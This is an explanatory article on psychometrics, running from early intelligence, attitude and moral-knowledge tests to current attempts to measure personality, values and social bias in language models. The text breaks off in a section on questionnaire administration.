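# Using human psychological tests to measure moral sense and bias in AI language models

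## Early tests of intelligence, personality and morality

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been giving them psychological tests written for humans, hoping to learn what moral values the models express and whether they treat some social groups worse than others. The tests come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures abilities, personality and attitudes. Most of the field's basic tools date from the first third of the twentieth century, as do many of the disputes about what a score means.

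A psychological test is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, that an examiner gives to everyone in the same way and scores by the same rule, so that people's results can be compared. Psychologists usually use tests to measure a trait, which is a lasting tendency, such as anxiety or honesty, that they cannot observe directly and must infer from answers to many items.

### Measuring intelligence

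In 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed the psychologist Alfred Binet to a commission on children who could not keep up in Paris schools. The commission wanted special classes for these children and needed a way to identify them. Binet had little faith in the usual method, which was to ask a physician. He complained that physicians listened at length to the parents and scarcely looked at the child, and that parents who wanted free board and lodging in an institution could coach a child to seem slow.

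Binet and Théodore Simon, a young physician, put together thirty short tests in rough order of difficulty. *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) gives the procedure for each. In the first, the examiner moves a lighted match in front of the child and watches whether the eyes follow it. In the fourth, the child has to tell a piece of chocolate from a wooden cube of about the same size. In later tests, the examiner asks what a fork is, or how a fly differs from a butterfly. The twenty-seventh test consists of questions such as what one should do when somebody who has given offence asks to be excused. The examination had to fit into twenty minutes because children tired after that. Binet was scathing about colleagues who composed tests from theory alone, likening them to a man who colonises Algeria on a map without taking off his dressing gown.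 He and Simon tried every test on children and threw out the ones that did not work.

Binet wrote that his scale ranked children but did not measure intelligence the way one measures a length. He thought the ranking was good enough for practical purposes.

Binet and Simon arranged their 1905 tests from easy to hard but did not assign them to ages. They sorted the tests by age in 1908, as the psychologist Henry Minton (1998) explains in an introduction to the paper, placing a test at the six-year level, for example, if at least 75% of six-year-olds passed it. A points rule followed in 1911, and Matthew Crump (2021) quotes Binet's example of it in *Intelligence Testing*. The examiner takes the age at which the child passes every test and adds a fifth of a year for each test the child passes beyond that age. In the example, an eight-year-old passes all the tests for year six, then two for year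 seven, three for year eight, two for year nine and one for year ten. The eight extra passes add 1.6 years, giving a level of 7.6. This figure is meaningful only in comparison with norms, the results of the children Binet and Simon had examined before. Using other children for the norms, or choosing other tests, would have produced a different figure.

Binet warned against placing absolute confidence in the fraction because it varied appreciably from one examination to the next. Psychologists now call the consistency of scores across repetitions, wordings or items of a test its reliability. Reliability alone is not enough to make a test useful. In the 1890s the American psychologist James McKeen Cattell measured Columbia students' reaction time, hearing and grip strength, among other things. Grip strength comes out much the same when measured twice, but Cattell found no consistent link between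 his tests and the students' grades, which suggests that the tests measured something other than mental ability. They lacked validity, meaning evidence that supports reading a score as a measure of what the test is meant to measure.

That judgement is based on the correlation, a number that runs from −1 (high scores on one measure go with low scores on the other) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (the two rise together). In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren's results in quite different subjects all correlated positively, so children who did well in one tended to do well in the rest. He proposed that every such test draws partly on one general factor, which he called *g*, and partly on something specific to itself.

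Each test has a loading, a number for how strongly it depends on *g*. If *g* is the only thing that two tests share, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of .9, .8 and .7 will then correlate at .72, .63 and .56. Psychologists can't observe the loadings, so they calculate them from the correlations. For example, .72 × .63 ÷ .56 is .81, the square of the first loading. Factor analysis is the general form of this procedure, and it explains the correlations among many items or tests by a few underlying dimensions, called factors. It doesn't establish whether a factor corresponds to anything in the mind, and psychologists have argued about this question for *g* ever since.

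The First World War brought these tests into mass use. Robert Yerkes, president of the American Psychological Association, organised the testing of about 1.75 million men in the US Army. Recruits who could read took a written test, Army Alpha; the others took Army Beta, which included tasks such as drawing the missing part of a picture. Both tests required considerable familiarity with American life. One Alpha question asked whether Crisco, an American brand of cooking fat, was a patent medicine, disinfectant, toothpaste or food product. Immigrants who had lived in the country longer scored higher, as one would expect if the tests measured familiarity with it. The psychologist Carl Brigham nonetheless interpreted the results as showing that white Americans were more intelligent than black Americans and immigrants, and Crump describes how he called for public action to stop a national decline.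 Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould, quoted in New Learning Online's *Yerkes’ Army Intelligence Tests*, reports that the testers assigned average mental ages of 11.34 to Russians, 11.01 to Italians and 10.74 to Poles. Gould held that speakers in Congress often cited these data before the Immigration Restriction Act of 1924, and that the harsh quotas on southern and eastern Europe might not have been introduced without the data. Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein disputed the second claim in 1983 because they had found little mention of the tests in the congressional record.

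### Questionnaires on personality and attitudes

The same war produced the first personality questionnaire. The Army wanted to know which recruits would break down under fire, but there were too many men for psychiatrists to interview. Robert Woodworth, a psychologist at Columbia, collected symptoms that psychiatrists had seen in nervous patients and turned them into 116 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man usually slept well. He called the questionnaire the Personal Data Sheet. The score was the number of answers that suggested a problem. The war ended before the Army could make much use of it, but the format remained in use. It relies on self-report, so the tester has to trust that people know the truth about themselves and will report it.

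Many more inventories appeared in the following years. Robert Bernreuter's *Personality Inventory* of 1931 had 125 questions and gave scores for four traits, including neurotic tendency and dominance. In 1935, John Flanagan applied factor analysis to the four scores and found that two factors accounted for nearly all the variation in them, so the answers did not support four separate traits.

Starke Hathaway's inventory, developed at the University of Minnesota, had 550 items, which people answered with "True", "False" or "Cannot Say". *Personality Testing in the Thirties and the Problem of the Individual* (Varel, 2013) quotes one about willingness to work for a circus if the money were right. Hathaway cared little what an item appeared to be about. He scored an item as a sign of depression only because depressed patients answered it differently from people who were not patients.

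Sociologists and psychologists meanwhile began to measure attitudes, including attitudes towards other nations and races. Emory Bogardus, a sociologist in Los Angeles, published a scale of social distance in 1925. It ranked relationships by closeness, from close kinship by marriage, through living on the same street and working in the same occupation, to exclusion from the country. Respondents marked which of these they would allow to members of a given group. Someone who would accept Armenians as in-laws will presumably accept them as neighbours too, so the closest relationship allowed can serve as the score.

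Most attitudes have no such ready-made scale, so Louis Thurstone, a psychologist in Chicago, used judges to build one. For a scale of attitudes to the church, which he published with Ernest Chave in 1929, he had 300 people sort 130 statements into eleven piles, from most favourable to least. He asked them to ignore their own opinions and decide only how favourable each statement was. The middle value of a statement's placements became its position on the scale. Thurstone discarded statements on which the judges disagreed widely. Respondents then ticked the statements they agreed with, and their score was the average position of those statements.

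That was laborious, and in 1932 Rensis Likert showed that testers could do without the judges. Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale, from strong approval to strong disapproval, and Likert added up the scores. Most questionnaires that researchers now give to language models have this form.

Likert also advised wording about half the statements in the opposite direction. A scale of honesty might include "I hand back money that a shop gives me by mistake" and "A small lie to a customer does no harm". An honest person would reject the second statement, which is called a reverse-keyed item, so the tester subtracts the answer from six before adding it to the total. Someone who marks "agree" (four points) beside every statement without reading gets four for the first and two for the second, which puts them in the middle of the scale. If all the statements were of the first kind,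 the same person would score as fairly honest.

Adding up items makes sense only if they hang together, and the usual check is a figure that Lee Cronbach published in 1951, known as Cronbach's alpha. For a test of k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score).

Variance measures how widely scores spread. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total score is the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the totals spread further apart and alpha rises towards one. Ten equally variable items that correlate with one another at .3 on average give an alpha of .81, and twenty such items give .90, so a long test can look very reliable even though any two of its items have little in common. Alpha also doesn't show what the items have in common, so a set of questions about Crisco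 and baseball might well have an excellent alpha.

### Ranking misdeeds

Binet had left out of his scale the children some physicians called "moral imbeciles", who were turbulent and rebellious but not necessarily less intelligent than the rest. Such children continued to puzzle clinicians. In *A Study of the Moral Development of Children*, Marie McGrath (1923) described a delinquent who passes the physical examination, scores normally on the intelligence test and comes from a good home, which leaves the diagnostician with no means of measuring the deficiency. She wanted a test of moral knowledge modeled on intelligence tests, and gave her questions, stories and pictures to about 4,000 schoolchildren. She also pointed out that intelligence tests already included moral questions. The American revision of Binet's scale had an item for eight-year-olds on what to do if a playmate hits you by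 accident, and examiners counted a good answer as a sign of intelligence.

The first well-known test for this purpose was older and much shorter than McGrath's. Guy Fernald, physician at a Massachusetts reformatory, published it in 1912. He wrote ten misdeeds on cards and asked people to rank them by seriousness. *A Comparative Study of the Intelligence of Delinquent Girls* (Augusta Bronner, 1914) reproduces them. They range from taking two or three apples from another man's orchard to setting fire to a house with people in it, and include breaking windows for fun, taking a cent from a blind man's cup, throwing hot water on a cat, accepting graft as a city official, and ruining "a nice girl" and then leaving her. Each card's score is its rank, from 1 (least bad) to 10 (worst).

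Bronner gave the cards to thirty girls in a New York detention home and to three groups for comparison: college students, working girls who attended evening classes, and domestic servants with no known wrongdoing. The table shows how many in each group placed each offence among the five milder ones.

| Offence | College students | Evening classes | Servants | Delinquent girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
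| Taking a cent from a blind man's cup | 74% | 48% | 41% | 30% |
| Throwing hot water on a cat | 83% | 45% | 58% | 49% |
| Taking graft as an official | 29% | 63% | 87% | 67% |

Schooling and social position seem to account for at least as much of the variation in the girls' judgements as delinquency does. The delinquent girls were harder on cruelty to the weak than the students were, and many explained that it is unfair to hurt an animal that cannot speak, but the evening-class girls judged the item about the cat much as the delinquents did. The servants, who had no known offences, differed more from the students on graft than the delinquents did. The delinquents differed clearly from all the other groups only on the item about the ruined girl, which 52% of them put among the three worst offences, against 73% to 84% in the other groups. Bronner had her own doubts about the test, because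 Fernald had designed it for boys and she thought the rankings were largely a product of environment. She also warned at the outset that knowing what is moral in no way guarantees acting on it.

Others continued this approach, including Samuel Kohs, an American psychologist and social worker who also invented a test of spatial reasoning with blocks. His ethical discrimination test, like Fernald's cards, served mainly to compare delinquents with other people.

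In *A Study in Statistical Ethics* (1923), Albert Brogan, a philosopher at the University of Texas, wanted to find out whether ordinary moral opinion contains a definite scale of better and worse. He objected that Fernald had picked the offences himself, because an investigator who does that may never learn what the public is concerned about. Brogan instead asked students in a beginners' ethics course to list the ten worst practices at their university. The sixteen named most often included cheating, dancing, drinking, stealing, swearing and vulgar talk. Between 1919 and 1921, 242 men and 292 women anonymously ranked the sixteen from worst to least bad.

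The men and the women produced almost the same list. Brogan measured the similarity with a rank correlation that Spearman had devised. The calculation squares the difference between each practice's place in the men's ranking and its place in the women's, then adds up the squares. Men thought gambling worse than drinking and women thought the opposite, so each practice differs by one place, and together they add 2. Swearing and Sabbath breaking also changed places, adding another 2. Gossip was thirteenth on the men's list and tenth on the women's, a difference of three places, which adds 9. That shift moved selfishness, idleness and snobbishness by one place each, adding 3. The other eight practices held the same place in both lists, so the total is 16.

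Two identical rankings of sixteen things would give a total of 0, and two exactly opposite rankings 1,360. If one shuffled the practices like cards, the total would come to about 680 on average. The coefficient measures how far the actual total lies from chance towards identity:

r = 1 − 16/680 ≈ .98.

Brogan found similarly high figures when he compared Texas with the universities of Chicago, Kansas and Wisconsin. The only real disagreement was over Sabbath breaking, which ranked eighth or ninth in Texas and fourteenth in the North.

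Brogan's correlation of .98 was between two averages, so it does not mean the students were nearly unanimous. He reported that individual votes typically differed from the average for each practice by 2.78 places among the men and 2.51 among the women, which is a lot on a list of sixteen. Averaging over a few hundred people had cancelled most of those differences. Brogan stressed that the scale described average opinion and set no standard for anyone to obey, and he did not want people to rush into using such rankings as moral tests of individuals.

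### Moral knowledge and cheating

The most thorough early attempt to test individuals came a few years later from Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who ran the Character Education Inquiry at Teachers College, Columbia University. *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (Hartshorne and May, 1927), a set of six articles first published in 1926 and 1927, described a battery of written tests for schoolchildren and compared the scores with what the children did when they had a chance to cheat.

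Some of the tests were close to vocabulary exercises, in which the child found the opposite of "kind" or picked the most likely, best and worst consequences of cheating from a list of five words. In Cause and Effect, the child marked a hundred statements true or false, including one that good marks are mainly a matter of luck. In Duties, the child said whether each of a hundred acts, such as reporting a classmate who cheats, was a duty, sometimes a duty, or not a duty. In Foresights, the child wrote down everything that might follow from an incident, such as a boy breaking a street lamp with a snowball. In Recognitions, the child classified acts as cheating, lying, stealing, some other wrong, or not wrong.

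Comprehensions followed Binet's pattern, describing a situation and several things one might do. Hartshorne and May first asked the children to mark what they *would* do, then to mark the *best* thing to do. The children almost always marked the same answer twice, so the investigators dropped the second request. It is more plausible that the first question failed to make the children predict their own behaviour than that they always did what they thought best.

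Provocations consisted of short stories about children who did something under pressure, and the respondent judged the deed right, wrong or excusable. This test raised most sharply the problem of who decides which answers are correct, since moral questions, unlike arithmetic, have no key that everybody accepts. For a key, Hartshorne and May turned to sixty graduate students who were taking a course on the psychology of character. This worked tolerably for Cause and Effect, where at least three-quarters of the students agreed on 77 of the 100 statements. Hartshorne and May still overruled the majority in a few cases where they suspected ignorance or mere convention, such as the statement that success always comes from hard work, which 55% of the class believed. On Duties they reversed about twenty verdicts.

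For the Provocations test, Hartshorne and May almost entirely stopped using the graduate students' answers as a basis for the key. In one story Henry sees a big bully strike a little boy, walks up and knocks the bully down. Of the graduate students, 45% called this right, 42% excusable and 13% wrong. In a class of sixth-graders, aged about eleven or twelve, 85% had called it right. Hartshorne and May gave two points for "wrong", one for "excusable" and none for "right", because they thought the key should follow the great moral ideals of history and not the conventions of the day. By that key, 87% of their own panel would have missed full marks on the item. They acknowledged that the standard was their own, and a key that does not simply reward agreeing with the majority has some merit. Still, a child may score low on such an item because they see nothing wrong with violence or because they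 think one should defend the weak, and the score is the same either way.

The researchers then compared the children's answers with their conduct. One measure of cheating was whether children improperly used an answer sheet while taking a test or marking their own papers. Another was whether they added to their own scores on a speed test while supposedly correcting it. Some single answers seemed to predict cheating. In one story, John cheats on a test to help his class win a contest. Only 14 of 358 children called this right, and 13 of them (93%) had cheated themselves. However, 216 of the 299 who called it wrong (72%) had also cheated.

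Hartshorne and May next looked for items that would separate honest children from dishonest ones. They compared their most honest pupils, from a private school, with twenty-five of the most deceptive, from an institution for children from broken homes, and kept the items on which the two groups differed most. The groups' scores on those items differed clearly. The investigators suspected that their method had exaggerated the difference, because among hundreds of items some will differ between any two groups by chance, and a scoring key built from such items works only on the children used to build it. They therefore tried the key on the twenty-five most honest and twenty-five most dishonest children from a suburban population of 500. The difference in moral knowledge shrank to 2.7 times its standard error (the margin expected from chance), short of the three they required. On a single measure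 of cheating, the same two groups differed by twelve times the standard error. Hathaway's inventory also used items chosen because they separated groups, so it carried the same risk, and the remedy was again to test the key on people who had not been used to build it.

Whole tests predicted cheating little better than single items did when the investigators compared individual children. They predicted it far better when the investigators compared classroom averages. The table gives the correlations with answer-sheet cheating. A negative figure means that higher moral knowledge went with less cheating. Principles and Applications are two other tests in the battery.

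| Test | Single children | Classroom averages |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and Effect | −.04 | +.28 |
| Duties | −.25 | −.35 |
| Comprehensions | −.18 | −.80 |
| Provocations | −.15 | −.53 |
| Principles | −.26 | −.49 |
| Applications | −.40 | −.49 |
| Vocabulary | −.15 | −.51 |

Poor reliability does not explain the weak correlations in the first column. Chance error in two measures pulls the correlation between them towards zero, but Spearman's standard correction for this changed the correlation for Comprehensions only from −.18 to −.24.

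Classrooms can show a link between moral knowledge and honesty that individual children do not, because pupils in a class share a teacher, a school and a set of habits. If the classrooms had been random groups of pupils, the two columns would agree apart from chance. But if one teacher talks a great deal about fairness and watches tests closely, and another does neither, the first teacher's class will know more and cheat less on average, even if the child who knows most in each class is as likely to cheat as any other. Hartshorne and May gave roughly this explanation. They concluded that an influence can hardly count as growth in character if it improves both answers and conduct without connecting the two in the child's mind.

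The classroom figures rest on between 8 and 18 classrooms each, so they need some caution. Differences in intelligence between classes also explain part of the pattern. With intelligence held constant, the correlation for Comprehensions stayed high at −.73, but those for Provocations and Vocabulary fell to −.20 and −.05. For cheating on the speed test, only one of the eight moral knowledge tests showed a significantly stronger relation among classrooms than among children. Teacher-rated helpfulness showed a pattern closer to that of answer-sheet cheating. Its correlation with Cause and Effect was .24 among children and .71 among thirteen classrooms.

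### Giving a questionnaire to a language model

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Its makers have usually trained it further to answer requests as an assistant would. Because it takes in and produces text, it can be given a written questionnaire. A researcher types in a statement and the answer options, has a second program read off the chosen option, and adds up the points by Likert's rule or whatever rule the test prescribes. Binet's question about the person who asks to be excused can be used unchanged, though his test with a lighted match cannot be used. Binet kept sweets at hand for children who would not speak, and Bronner spent about two hours with each girl. A model needs no coaxing, and the researcher can give it the same item a thousand times, worded differently each time, in new conversations that carry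 nothing over from earlier ones. The result is still a written answer, like those of the 299 children who said that John was wrong to cheat.

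## Choosing a test and deciding who the respondent is

Before testing a language model, a researcher has to choose what to measure and decide what counts as a respondent. Hartshorne and May didn't have to make the second decision, since every score belonged to a child. With language models the second decision is the harder one, and much of the disagreement over results comes from researchers making it differently.

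### What to measure

People who ask about a model's morals or bias may have any of several properties in mind. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) borrows a distinction from human psychology between personality, which is how someone typically acts, and values, which are what someone finds important in life. Questionnaires on moral values record which principles the respondent endorses, while tests of moral reasoning examine the considerations that lead to a verdict. Tests of social bias, meaning unequal treatment or evaluation of social groups, usually measure attitudes to women or to a racial minority. The table gives one widely used test for each property.

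| Property | Test | Length | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Big Five Inventory | 44 items | Agreement, 1 to 5 |
| Endorsed moral values | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 30 items | Relevance or agreement, six-point scale |
| Quality of moral reasoning | Defining Issues Test, second version | 5 dilemmas, 12 considerations each | Rate each consideration, then rank the top four |
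| Social bias | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | 22 items | Agreement, 0 to 5 |

The Big Five are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). The IPIP-NEO, a 300-item inventory, covers these traits in more detail. The HEXACO questionnaire, which many researchers use in its 60-item version, adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, so it comes closer to measuring morality than the others do.

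A score on one of these tests is a poor guide to the others. An agreeable person may keep quiet about a theft to avoid a quarrel. Someone can reject every statement on a sexism scale and still prefer male applicants. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues therefore treated sexism, racism and morality as separate properties and examined the tests for each on 17 models.

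An ability test has right answers, so a model that passes has shown some ability, whatever goes on inside it. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) points out that testers can usually measure personality and values directly only by relying on the respondent's introspection. People disagree about whether a model has anything to introspect on. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) avoid the dispute by defining a model's trait or value as a systematic pattern in its answers, with no claim about an inner state. Under this definition, an "agreeable" model answers the test items as agreeable people do, but it may not behave agreeably elsewhere.

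Lin (2026) argues in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that how much evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. To describe one model's pattern of answers, the researcher has to show that the pattern holds when questions are repeated and reworded, and that it relates to other measures as it should. To claim that the model is more agreeable than the average American, the researcher also has to show that equal scores mean equal agreeableness in both.

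### Screening the items

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing LLMs*, consider the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into sixteen types, suitable for most models because it requires only a seventh-grade reading level. That gives reason to think that models can parse the items, but not that the items apply to them. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, cite "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around" as items from human personality questionnaires that don't apply to models, since models don't attend parties or have belongings. Other items presuppose a body, a childhood or membership of a racial group.

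One way to screen a test is to ask, for each item, what would make an answer true of the respondent. For some items, nothing would. The model may refuse to answer these, but it may also return a number, which then counts toward the total score like any other.

Lin advises rewriting such items to keep the core of the trait, remove wording that fits only humans, and refer to something observable in the model's output. This works better for some items than for others. "I leave my belongings around" could become "I leave stray notes and abandoned passages in documents that I edit". The new item still seems to be about clearing up after oneself, and a researcher can check the answer by giving the model a document to edit. "I am the life of the party" might become "I keep conversations lively and bring up new subjects", but this loses most of the trait. Extraverted people seek out company and enjoy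 it, whereas a chatbot is in company whenever it is running, so the new item measures only a chatty style, which a developer can switch on with one line of instructions.

Bogardus's social distance scale poses a different problem because it asks whether respondents would accept members of a group as relatives by marriage, and a language model has no relatives. A researcher could instead ask whether the model would advise a landlord to let a flat to members of that group. The answer might matter more to those people than the model's answer to the original question, but it would measure discrimination in advice rather than the closeness that the respondent personally accepts.

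Some changes are as small as a pronoun. The usual questionnaires on general values describe a person (for example, "It is important to her to be rich") and ask how similar the respondent is. Men get a version with "he" and women get one with "she". In *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) changed the pronoun to "they" to avoid suggesting a gender to the model. Pellert and colleagues instead gave models both versions of a 57-item values questionnaire and treated differences between the scores as a sign of gender bias. Most differences were small. The largest was for DeBERTa, which scored noticeably higher on achievement when the items used "he".

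The human norms apply to the original wording, so someone who rewrites half the items has in effect written a new test and must validate it. Leaving the items unchanged nominally preserves the comparison with people, but then it is unclear what the model's "agree" refers to.

### One model

The simplest respondent is a single model that gets no character description and answers each item once. Pellert and colleagues tested models this way. The idea of giving mental tests to machines goes back to the 1960s, when Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies from an intelligence test, but for decades the idea was limited to tests of ability. Pellert and colleagues proposed a field called "AI psychometrics" that would also cover personality, values and attitudes. They reasoned that models learn from text that contains traces of its many authors' personalities and prejudices, and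 that questionnaires could reveal these traces.

Pellert and colleagues used fairly small, openly available models that estimate whether one sentence follows from another. For each item, such a model gives a probability to every answer option, and the researchers calculated the usual scores from these probabilities. Six English-language models had similar Big Five profiles, high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the models scored higher on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans do. One multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, scored higher on agreeableness in English than in German. The researchers suggest that the translation or the training text in each language may be responsible. Either way, it is hard to read the score as a trait the model has regardless of language. Pellert and colleagues called the talk of traits metaphorical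 and listed reliability and validity as open problems.

If one model answers a test once, a researcher can compare its profile with human averages but cannot calculate Cronbach's alpha, which compares variances across respondents and so needs more than one.

Some researchers try to get more respondents by asking the same model repeatedly. Models usually produce text by picking each word at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the model always picks the most likely word; at higher settings it may answer the same item differently each time. In one of the first personality studies of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, Miotto and colleagues gave it the HEXACO and a 21-item values scale at eleven temperatures. They collected 100 answers per item at each temperature except zero, where one was enough. They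 also asked for its age and gender, and the answers gave an average age of 27.5 and were female in two-thirds of the runs.

GPT-3's average personality scores looked similar to those of humans, but the correlations between its scores did not. In the human data for the values scale, achievement and power correlate at .98, compared with .17 across GPT-3's runs. Miotto and colleagues sent each item in a separate prompt (the text that a model receives), so the 37th answer to one item had no connection with the 37th answer to the next, although they counted both as the same participant's. At any fixed temperature, correlations should therefore be about zero. Miotto and colleagues also tried keeping earlier answers in the prompt, which brought the value scores closer to those of human samples.

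Even with that link, a thousand runs of one model are repeated measurements of a single respondent. They show precisely how often this model gives each answer under this prompt, but not how models differ. If a significance test counts the runs as a thousand people, almost any difference between two models will come out significant. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, and Lin recommends choosing the unit of analysis in advance to avoid it.

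### Many models

Taking each model as one respondent comes closest to human testing, since the scores then vary between individuals and the researcher can correlate them. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 models and compared them with 20,993 people. A sample of 56 is small for this purpose, and repeated runs enlarge it less than one might hope. If N runs come from models with m runs each, the number of independent respondents to which they are equivalent, for estimating an average, is

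n = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between models. Ten models with 100 runs each give 1,000 runs. If half the variance lies between models, the sample is worth 1,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 20 respondents.

The same calculation applies to a sample of models, because models can be related. A developer often releases one model in several sizes, or trains two assistants from the same starting point, and such models share most of their training text. The personality study described next tested 18 models from only four developers. If half the variance lay between developers, the 18 would provide as much information as six or seven independent models. There is also no population of models to sample at random, so an average over "language models" depends heavily on which ones the researcher includes.

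### One model under many personas

The strongest case that a human test can work on models uses another kind of respondent, a model answering as a persona. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues prompted each model to answer as a series of personas, each defined by a character description. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

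The personas were 50 short self-descriptions. One describes a person who likes mushroom ravioli, works in an animal shelter and has never met their father. Serapio-García and colleagues combined each description with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which made 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent answered 419 items: the IPIP-NEO, the Big Five Inventory, and eleven tests of related traits such as aggression and creativity. Every item went in a separate prompt, as in the GPT-3 study, but all of a respondent's prompts included the same persona. For each item, the researchers recorded the answer option that the model rated most probable.

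The models' scores then had to meet the requirements that psychologists set for a human test. Answers to the items for each trait had to be consistent with one another, as measured by Cronbach's alpha and two similar statistics. Scores for the same trait on the two personality inventories had to agree, which psychologists call convergent validity. The inventories also had to distinguish between traits, so that extraversion on one correlated much more strongly with extraversion on the other than with agreeableness. Serapio-García and colleagues required same-trait correlations to be higher by an average of at least .40. Finally, the scores had to correlate with the eleven other tests about as they do in people.

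The table shows the agreement between the two inventories for eight of the 18 models. "Base" marks a model that was not further trained to follow instructions. A number followed by B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Correlation for the same trait | Lead over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | .05 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | .87 | .41 |
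| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | .00 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .82 | .39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | .80 | .40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 |

All six base models failed. PaLM 62B had alphas between −.55 and .67, while its instruction-trained counterpart, Flan-PaLM 62B, had alphas in the mid to high .90s. Larger instruction-trained models mostly did better, and five of the twelve reached the required lead of .40: the three Flan-PaLM models with 62 billion parameters or more, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. Flan-PaLM 540B did best overall. For example, its conscientiousness scores correlated at .74 with valuing achievement and .73 with valuing conformity, and conscientiousness is also associated with both values in people.

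Serapio-García and colleagues next tried to set the models' personalities by adding adjectives such as "talkative" or "irresponsible" to the prompt. They combined these with qualifiers like "a bit" or "extremely" to produce nine levels of each trait. In eleven of the twelve models they tested, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least .80. The size of the effect varied more: on a scale from 1 to 5, moving from the lowest level to the highest shifted the typical score of Flan-PaLM 540B by 3.67 points and that of Mistral 7B Instruct by only 0.78. Setting all five traits at once was harder, though the best models' scores still shifted by 2.5 points or more on average.

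They also had the largest model from each family write social media posts under the same prompts, and used separate software to rate the personality in the posts. Questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at .67 on average, against .38 in earlier research on people. The comparison is skewed in the models' favor because, unlike the people in the earlier research, the models were given a character to play. The same prompt, such as one describing someone as extremely anxious, produced both the questionnaire answers and the posts, and the prompts covered the whole range from one extreme to the other.

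### Does the score belong to the model or the persona?

That difficulty extends to the whole design, because all the variation in the main study came from the prompts while the model stayed the same. A high alpha therefore means that when a persona raises the answer to one extraversion item, it raises the answers to the others. One would expect this from a program that has learned which characteristics go together in descriptions of people. The alpha doesn't show whether the model has its own level of extraversion, or how it would answer with no biography in the prompt. The effective sample is also smaller than 1,250 respondents, because each of the 50 biographies appears 25 times.

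Other studies show that models readily fill in a character from a few facts. *Is persona enough for personality?* (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 1,000 descriptions that specified some traits along with details of the person's life. The model kept to the specified traits in 72% of cases and tended to give high scores on traits that the description left out. The person's age and number of children also significantly affected the overall profile. In *Value Portrait* (2025), telling GPT-4o to answer as an atheist lowered its score for valuing tradition by 0.51, while Hindu, Jewish, Muslim and Protestant personas raised it by 0.13 to 0.47. These results help show how the model pictures religious people, which matters for social bias, but the scores are hardly a measure of how much GPT-4o itself values tradition.

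Defenders of the persona design can point out that the base models received the same biographies and failed, so the prompts alone cannot explain the result. But whatever made the instruction-trained models' answers coherent seems to be a skill. Serapio-García and colleagues observe that reliability and validity improved along with reading comprehension and reasoning, and they suspect a common cause. If they are right, the study shows how well a model can portray a person, which is not evidence that the model has that person's traits.

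A better defence is that the claim was always narrower. Serapio-García and colleagues write of "synthetic" personality in a model's output under particular prompts, and *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* likewise defends such tests as descriptions of behaviour under stated conditions that do not presuppose human traits. Such descriptions are useful because companies routinely deploy models with instructions about character and tone. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that personality prompts can also change results on tests of capability and safety. But a given wording may not work as intended. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared descriptions meant to make models more or less willing to take risks. Measured risk-taking rose with the level described, but two of the eight wordings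 in the main set had no useful effect on behaviour, including one that told the model it generally saw risk-taking as unwise.

The scores are easy to shape, which also counts against reading them as lasting traits. Zierahn and colleagues list six features that psychologists expect of personality, including stability over time and consistency across situations, and conclude that models fully meet none of them. Serapio-García and colleagues treat the fact that scores follow the prompt as evidence of validity. If a human applicant could score as anxious or calm on request, a psychologist would doubt the questionnaire. Both readings are reasonable, because a test that tracks an assigned character well may still be useless for finding out what a model is like when no character has been assigned.

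Meyer and colleagues gave the same 300-item inventory to models without personas and found that the differences between them came mostly from response bias, a tendency to prefer one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of the item's content. This is consistent with the persona results, because the content of a biography can shift one model's answers coherently even if models without biographies differ mainly in how they use the scale.

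## Giving the questionnaire and detecting response bias

A person filling in a questionnaire works through the items in the printed order, remembers earlier answers and ticks a box. With a language model, the researcher has to decide whether the model can see its earlier answers, how to word the instructions, what order to list the options in, how to determine its answer, and what to do if it doesn't give one. Each decision can change the score, sometimes by more than changing the persona does.

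### One conversation or many

If each item goes into its own conversation, their order cannot matter, because each conversation contains only one. In a running conversation, the model receives all the earlier items and its own answers with each new item, which is closer to what a person experiences.

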